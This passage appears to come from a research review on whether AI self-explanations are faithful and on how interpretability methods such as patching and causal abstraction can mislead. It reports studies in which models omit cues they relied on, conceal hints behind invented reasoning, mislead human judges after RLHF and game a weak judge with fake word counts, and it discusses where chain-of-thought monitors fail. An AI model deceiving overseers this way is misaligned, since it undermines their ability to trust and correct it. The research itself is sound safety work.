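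Ferreira and colleagues also classified individual explanations as unfaithful if they left out the cue and the answer matched the cue only when the cue was present. The number of unfaithful explanations rose steadily as the judge had more responses to choose from. However, they compared the chosen response with a random response to the prompt without the cue, rather than the best of 16. In Math Book, that would raise the count even if the model relied on the solution no more than before.

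#### Training on the judge's preferences

Ferreira and colleagues next trained the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). They sampled ten responses to each prompt and trained the model to make the judge's highest-ranked response more likely and the lowest-ranked one less likely. They did this with both the 27-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter one.

They also tried a repair that gives the judge some evidence about the model. If the answer matched the cue but the answer to the prompt without the cue did not, they added a sentence to the response before the judge read it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations, first for the model's single most likely response and then for the majority answer among 16:

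| | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Larger judge | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger judge, with repair | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| Smaller judge | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller judge, with repair | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |

Preference training raised the percentage in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions come from the smaller judge on BiasQA, so the harm depends on which explanations the judge rates highly.

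The repair lowered the percentage in all eight comparisons with ordinary DPO, but the majority figures for Math Book stayed above their starting point. When the judge only selected among finished responses, the repair closed the gap between prompts with and without the cue by 41 per cent on Math Book and 71 per cent on BiasQA. A simpler version adds the sentence whenever the two answers differ, so it doesn't need to know which answer the cue favours. It closed the gap by 9 per cent on Math Book and 32 per cent on BiasQA.

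The added sentence is the same whether or not the explanation already mentions the cue. This removes the advantage of leaving the cue out but gives no bonus for mentioning it, so the repair mainly discourages using the cue at all. The repair also requires a good version of the prompt without the cue. Ferreira and colleagues could write one because they had planted the cue themselves, and they note that doing so is much harder when an influence is subtle.

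### Omissions without a judge to please

Models also leave out influences on their answers when no judge has rewarded the omission. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers, and checking whether a model that switches to that answer mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that models often don't. On one task in Hase and Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a monitor reading the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b caught only 12 per cent of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

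An explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) supports this reading by sampling many explanations for the same question. With the professor's hint, the chance of finding a faithful explanation among 16 attempts was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, but below 0.5 for two other models. Sampling more explanations barely helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. This defence has limited practical value because a reader normally sees only one explanation. The variation between samples also makes selection important, because a judge can choose between explanations that mention the hint and explanations that don't.

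Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar problem without planting anything. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is the Ajay River south of Salar de Arizaro?" and the same question with the places swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. Each of its arguments was coherent, but they used different rules. For the first question it compared hemispheres, and for the second it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

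Such contradictions ranged from 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, though newer models have since replaced all of these models. Different wordings might also lead a model to recall different facts, which could produce contradictions even if its reasoning isn't justifying a fixed answer. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that the models' activations partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began. Rewards for pleasing people can't be the only cause, because the contradictions also occurred in 3.25 per cent of pairs for a Llama model that had received no feedback training, compared with 2.09 per cent for a related model that had.

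Training a model only on its decisions can also produce explanations that omit the real reasons for those decisions. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to make biased loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model came to decide entirely by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. The researchers describe the work as incomplete.

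### Misleading people and hiding hints

Human judges, like reward models, can mistake a convincing argument for a correct one. In an early test, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model built from people's judgements (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After training, they approved 6 percentage points more of the model's answers, although its accuracy barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The trained model's arguments more often used selective or invented evidence.

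In a programming task, a model was rewarded when its programs passed their two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code. People then accepted wrong programs more often, by 18.3 points, even though the programs had become harder to read. So a response can become more convincing without becoming clearer. The study measured whether answers were correct, not whether explanations were faithful, and a bad argument for a wrong answer may still be the model's real reason for giving it.

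In *Believe it or Not*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Singhal and Kumar deliberately trained the small model Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them, and to invent plausible reasoning instead. It answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without, and it never mentioned a hint. Because they trained the model to behave this way, the result shows that training can produce the behaviour but not how often ordinary training does.

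Singhal and Kumar then looked for traces of the change with cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model. The transcoders reconstructed the altered model's activations poorly in layers 20 to 23, which suggests that training had added new computation there. The pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and wrong hints (correlation 0.971). This does not prove, as they claim, that the model conceals hints regardless of their content, because they also report that the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change and that the transcoders could not distinguish reading a hint from a harmless change of format.

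Asking a judge to check the reasoning does not necessarily help. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that training them for accuracy generally lowered the faithfulness of their reasoning, as rated by another language model. When the reward also required the reasoning to be consistent with the answer, the models came to rely on shortcuts and did not learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning.

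Commercial developers have accidentally exposed reasoning to this pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that gave the reward function access to about 8 per cent of chains of thought during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found similar errors in the training of several of its models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis that the exposure did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A grader with access to the reasoning may give it little weight, so these accidents are a weaker test than an experiment in which hiding a cue clearly raises the score.

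### Evidence that self-explanations carry information

Self-explanations can be unreliable and still contain information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, along with moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as the observers who predict a model's answers to altered questions. If a is their accuracy without the model's explanation and b their accuracy with it, the score is

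(b − a) / (1 − a)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the score is 30 per cent. The models' scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

To test whether any sensible explanation would have improved the predictions, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations still did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit, even though they came from models with no access to the one being explained.

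Explanations misled every predictor in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest models and about 7 per cent for the most capable ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The average score was 6 per cent on moral dilemmas and 43 per cent on diabetes.

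A further analysis of checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3, an open model, suggests that self-explanations may become *more* faithful during the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Ferreira and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that feedback training harms faithfulness in general. The two studies also use different kinds of tasks. In Math Book, an accurate explanation reveals that the model broke an instruction, whereas a model predicting heart disease has no obvious incentive to hide that it relied on age.

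### Rewards based on what the model does

A judge can do better if it knows how the model behaves when the input changes. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen3 model this way, in several steps:

1. Add a hint to a question and run the model with and without it.
2. Show a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the version with the hint, and ask it to predict the answer without the hint.
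3. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning to state that the hint influenced it, and keep a rewrite that lets the simulator predict correctly.
4. Train the model towards reasoning that passes this test and away from reasoning that fails.

After training, the monitor caught 87 per cent of the hints that mattered on the task where it had previously caught 12 per cent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion but wrote that it agreed because the offence was trivial. Afterwards, it argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view. The training was not meant to stop the model from deferring to her.

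The improvement partly carried over to new kinds of hint. A combined measure of the Qwen3 model's detection rate and false alarms rose from 34 to 72 per cent for hints that favour an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Training on more varied changes to the question improved the simulator's predictions by about 2 points, and training on hints did not help with those changes.

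In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) applied the reward more narrowly. They inserted a word into a question, such as changing "Jordan stayed late" to "Jordan secretly stayed late", and recorded whether the answer changed. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned a word that changed the answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Only the explanation's text contributed to the training loss. In a balanced set of examples, always or never mentioning the word gives no correlation between mention and influence. After training, the correlation reached 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B.

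Training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer did not have this effect. They learned to detect the influence, but when asked to explain themselves, they still wrote that the word did not matter. Cheah and colleagues report higher correlations for hints about what a user or teacher believes. However, they give the same figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for this yes-or-no training and for training on explanations, so those results need confirmation.

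Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on examples instead of a reward. For each text, they found the single word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, then trained the model to name it. An explanation passed if hiding the named word changed the answer. On a sentiment task, 25.5 per cent of explanations from the larger of their two models passed, up from 14.0 per cent. The score fell in a few other settings. The improvement carried over to explanations of several words and to different formats, such as editing a sentence so that the answer flips.

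These training examples show how hard it is to supply correct explanations. Doi and colleagues call them "pseudo-faithful", and only about a third of those for the sentiment task passed the test. For the earlier review that contained both "great" and "superb", no one-word explanation could pass.

#### Proxies of a better kind

These training signals are better than a judge's opinion of the text because they depend on how the model behaves, but they are all still proxies, and each covers only part of what a faithful explanation should convey. Cheah and colleagues' reward checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so "The word 'secretly' made no difference" would count as a mention even if the word had changed the answer. Hase and Potts's reward can establish that a hint affected the answer, but not whether the model deferred to the professor or reinterpreted the evidence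 in the professor's favour.

Some results suggest that models already fit the measure more closely than its purpose. In Cheah and colleagues' experiment, explanations became shorter, especially when the model left out the inserted word. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention a word wrongly, but they also give the reader less information. The researchers labelled which words were influential before training and did not update those labels. Part of the measured improvement in how well explanations matched decisions might therefore have come from the decisions changing to fit the old labels.

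Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that even an imperfect judge can encourage honesty if telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the judge. At OpenAI, they trained models to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had met the user's requirements. The reward for this "confession" depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one still earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. A model that cheated can often point to exactly how it did so, which makes an honest confession easier to verify.

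To test this, they used a judge that was bad at counting words. Asked for sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. This is good evidence that optimization against a weak judge need not corrupt a report. However, these confessions were about sentence length, which anyone can check without knowing how the model produced the sentence. A monitor checking whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer often did worse with confessions than with the model's chain of thought.

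### Which rewarded properties have reduced faithfulness

In experiments where researchers knew the right answer, rewarding *sparsity* has produced false descriptions, such as Olah's memorizing latent and the mixed features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs. Neither result is about models explaining themselves. Doi and colleagues' one-word training examples limited how much an explanation could convey, but training on them still improved most scores.

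The evidence on *legibility* is less direct. Ferreira and colleagues showed that rewarding text a judge prefers can make self-explanations less faithful. Their judges favoured answers that looked correct and obedient, not ones that were easy to read, so the experiment shows damage from rewarding plausibility. The claim that rewarding ease of reading alone would do the same still rests on argument, and Wen and colleagues' harder-to-read programs are a reason to treat plausibility and legibility separately.

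The case against rewarding *cross-seed consistency* is also only theoretical. It is that runs could be made to agree by giving them all the same fixed dictionary. Archetypal SAEs and Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty both raised agreement across seeds, and neither study found such harm.

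## What interventions and planted ground truth can establish

A researcher can score an explanation for sparsity, stability or readability without changing the model. In an *intervention*, the researcher changes an input or an internal state and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. An explanation that has nothing to do with the model should usually fail this test. Some researchers regard the test as close to measuring faithfulness. Others consider it another proxy, because the output can change as predicted for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

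### Swapping Texas for California

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and shows whether the model's answer depends on it. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into a run on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching an activation from the first run into the second changes the second answer to "Paris", the patched component matters for recalling where a landmark is. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to an activation instead of copying a value from another run.

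In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and drew a graph of how the active ones influenced each other. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to produce "Austin".

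The graph describes the transcoder, which may not compute the answer the way the model does, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for saying a capital, the model's completions were no longer capitals. They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the latents that represented California. When they activated those latents in the original prompt and suppressed the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

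This is good evidence that Haiku can use a state's identity to choose a capital, since a memorized link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped the latents before measuring any effects, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results. But the swap does not show that the model relied on this step alone, and the researchers conclude that the two-step reasoning coexisted with a shortcut. The swap also does not show everything the California latents do. They might simply make "Sacramento" more likely because the word is associated with California. Asking for the state's largest city would help to settle this, because the same swap should produce "Los Angeles" if the latents represent the state.

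Another of their experiments included a control of this kind. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, they suppressed latents for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green". This intervention changed the probability of the final word only at the line break, where the model seemed to plan its rhyme. If it had merely made "green" more likely, it should have worked at other positions too.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic, because the intervention method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

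An ablation that leaves a network's answer unchanged can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a "hydra effect", in which other parts of the network compensate for a component a researcher has removed. The answer stays the same even if the component normally helps to produce it.

### A patch that opens an unused path

Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activation instead of the whole activation. If v is a vector of length 1, patching along it from input A into input B gives

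h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

The patch replaces B's value along v with A's and leaves the rest unchanged. Many researchers find v with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains v until patching along it changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues argue that this search can create a variable that the model does not use.

They illustrate the problem with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then outputs

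2 × (second value) + 1 × (third value) = x

The first value is *disconnected*, because nothing reads it. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is always zero in normal runs but would change the output if it were not. The third carries x to the output. Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected and dormant directions, and patch from the input 5 into the input 1:

h_patched = (1, 0, 1) + (5/√2 − 1/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1)

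The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if v held the value of x. But the third value is still 1, and the change came entirely through the second, which is never active in a normal run. Patching either of the first two values alone would not have changed the output. The effect required both the disconnected direction, which differs between the inputs, and the dormant one, which affects the output when active.

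Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and must complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". It needs information about which name came first, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed almost nothing to this. They nevertheless used DAS to find a direction in that MLP, and they also found one in the *residual stream*, the running sum of the outputs of earlier layers. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Above 100 per cent, the preference reversed on average.

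| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the entire MLP activation had a slight opposite effect. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component of it that cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream has neither problem, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a faithful case.

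Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it would reject a correct explanation. They applied it to the small network's third hidden value, which everyone agrees carries x. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that is disconnected from the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

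That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. It also removes the loss for the misleading direction, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish the two directions here. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

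Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to need explaining. Only 4.2 per cent of answers changed, although the model normally gets 91.6 per cent right. A drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove half of a preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that networks often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with effects this large could change the answer.

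The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the names' order in the residual stream and hardly at all in the MLP. They reject the word "illusion" because they regard an unused path as a real fact about the network. The path does exist, and someone who wants to control GPT-2 could use it. But its existence does not support the claim that GPT-2 used this MLP to track the names in an ordinary run, and the result for the whole MLP is evidence against that claim.

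### Many perfect explanations of one network

Even a network with six hidden units can have thousands of explanations that pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, including

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

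(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both formulas are right for every input but use different intermediate steps. The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every circuit in it. They found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to read its units as logic gates consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

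They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units that matched their intermediate steps. Units counted as a match only if patching them changed the network's output exactly as changing the step would change the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not settle which algorithm the network used or which units carried it out.

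Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer interpretations fit a network that has to compute more functions.

These tiny networks have only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so researchers have few chances to prove an explanation wrong. A language model responds to far more inputs, and researchers can patch it in far more ways, but it also has many more components to build an explanation from. When Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

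Preferring the sparsest explanation does not always leave only one. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, sparsity did not single out one explanation, and they question why one extra node should be enough to reject an entirely different account. They suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to cover all of the network's states, with a justification for leaving any component out. Having several explanations may not matter to people who only want to predict or control the network, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know which steps the network used.

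### Mappings that do the algorithm's work

The test with candidate algorithms is an example of *causal abstraction*. In this sense, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. The usual score is *interchange accuracy*, the share of patches after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

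A researcher needs a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables to decide which interventions on the network correspond to which interventions on the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find the variables for these results in groups of individual neurons, but found them after rotating the activations. In general, they transform an activation h with a reversible function φ, patch some coordinates of φ(h), and then reverse the transformation.

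The choice of φ matters a great deal. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs that task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation exists for every possible output. A complicated enough φ can then act as a lookup table that sends each patched activation to one with the required output. In that case φ carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn the final activation into an answer.

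Their experiments went further and matched an algorithm even to networks that could not perform the task. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a complex φ, language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex φ matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

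Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations. But that assumes the model encodes its variables simply, which is partly what they want to find out. It also extends Ayonrinde and Jaburi's preference for simple explanations to the mapping between explanation and network. Researchers could count the mapping's length as part of the explanation's length, which would heavily penalize a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and they note that researchers who train probes have debated the same trade-off without settling it.

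Testing a mapping on new material is a partial safeguard. The complex mapping did badly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that it had memorized the names in the training data. Even a successful match under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

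#### When simple mappings fail too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, shows that linear mappings can also find steps that a model does not use. In its thought experiment, a language model is given an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along a direction halfway between the two would make a change of gender appear to control the verb.

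They then found such a case in Pythia 1B. They trained a mapping, made of a rotation and a linear step on two coordinates, to fit a rule that English doesn't have, under which "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". On new prompts, patching strongly shifted the model towards the verb that this rule required. A competent model has no reason to contain the rule, and Pythia does not follow it in normal runs.

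*Parasite Features* treats Makelov and colleagues' example as a special case of this problem. In general, neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. For example, the model may use gender to choose pronouns and number to choose verbs, and the mapping joins the two. Searching for unused paths could therefore miss the error.

### Testing methods where the answer is known

Researchers can measure how often successful interventions are misleading by testing them on models with a known, deliberately planted mechanism.

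Some of these networks are built by hand, like the small network that outputs x and the ones that Olah and Lange and colleagues used to test transcoders. Others are produced by compilers such as Tracr, which Google DeepMind released in 2023 and which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. In both cases researchers know every step of the computation. They can also train an ordinary model to behave in a particular way, as Anthropic did when it taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, and then check whether an auditor identifies the hidden motive correctly. But they know only what they trained into the model, not how its layers produce the behaviour, so such a model is better for testing claims about motives than claims about individual steps.

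A benchmark without a planted answer can leave open whether an explanation is faithful. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, includes a task in which Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The benchmark proposes that the model might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so the model should carry. If the model uses this variable, patching in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

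Rotations could not match this variable to Llama. Sutter and colleagues got a strong match in several layers with their slightly more flexible mapping, which on a score of interchange accuracy alone would look like a success. They then removed the two dimensions that the mapping had found in layer 20:

| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions that seemed to hold the carry | 98.8% |
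| Two random dimensions, average of ten trials | 99.12% |

Removing the dimensions that seemed to control carrying hardly affected the model's addition. Within those dimensions, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For the genuine rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, the two corresponding directions lined up. A similar mapping could use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten. These results make it unlikely that Llama uses the variable the mapping found, but they don't rule it out, because other components may have compensated for the removal and nobody knows how Llama adds.

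Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina knew which vectors made up each MLP output in their sparse transformer, so they could measure how closely SAE and transcoder latents matched those vectors. No comparable figure exists for the carry in Llama.

#### From built models to ordinary ones

Results from planted mechanisms may not carry over to ordinary models. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, a hand-built network for the task with two pairs of objects keeps each variable in its own neurons. The trained network for the same task had mixed its variables together, so a method that looks only at neurons would pass on the hand-built network and fail on the trained one. Deliberately training a behaviour into a model might also leave a clearer trace than ordinary training, which would make methods look better than they are.

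Failures may not carry over to ordinary models either. For example, the lookup table that Lange and colleagues found may be possible only in a network with very few inputs. Researchers would learn more by testing the same methods on a series of models that gradually become more like ordinary ones, for instance with more tasks and less tidy representations. They could then check whether the ranking of methods stays the same.

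False explanations are easier to plant than true ones. For example, researchers can test the false rule linking gender to verbs on any competent English model. They can therefore estimate how often a method accepts false explanations of the models they care about. It is harder to measure how often the method accepts true explanations of those models, so for now researchers mostly estimate that rate on specially built ones. How strongly a passed test supports an explanation depends on both rates.

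### Matching the evidence to the claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between measurement and claim among the field's main sources of error. For example, a researcher might show that a probe can read a concept from a model's activations and report this as evidence that the model computes with the concept. Geiger and colleagues set a higher standard for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state has to carry information about the property, the system has to use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A patch can test the last condition. If a researcher changes the state to represent "match" when two objects differ, the network should give the answer that would be right if they matched.

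The table applies the same approach to four common claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| This input mattered | A realistic change to the input changes the output more than similar changes elsewhere do | A high attention weight or a bright region on a saliency map |
| This state is represented | A simple readout works on new inputs and beats the same readout on a randomized network, and patching the state changes several related answers as the claim predicts | A readable label, or a probe that does better than guessing |
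| This step was used for this answer | Removing or swapping the state changes this answer as predicted, through a path that is active in the normal run, while false steps fail the same test | A successful patch along a direction trained to produce that effect |
| This is the whole mechanism | Every step passes the test above, the explanation predicts the effects of new inputs and combined interventions, the parts left out make no difference, and rival explanations fail | A small circuit that gives the right outputs |
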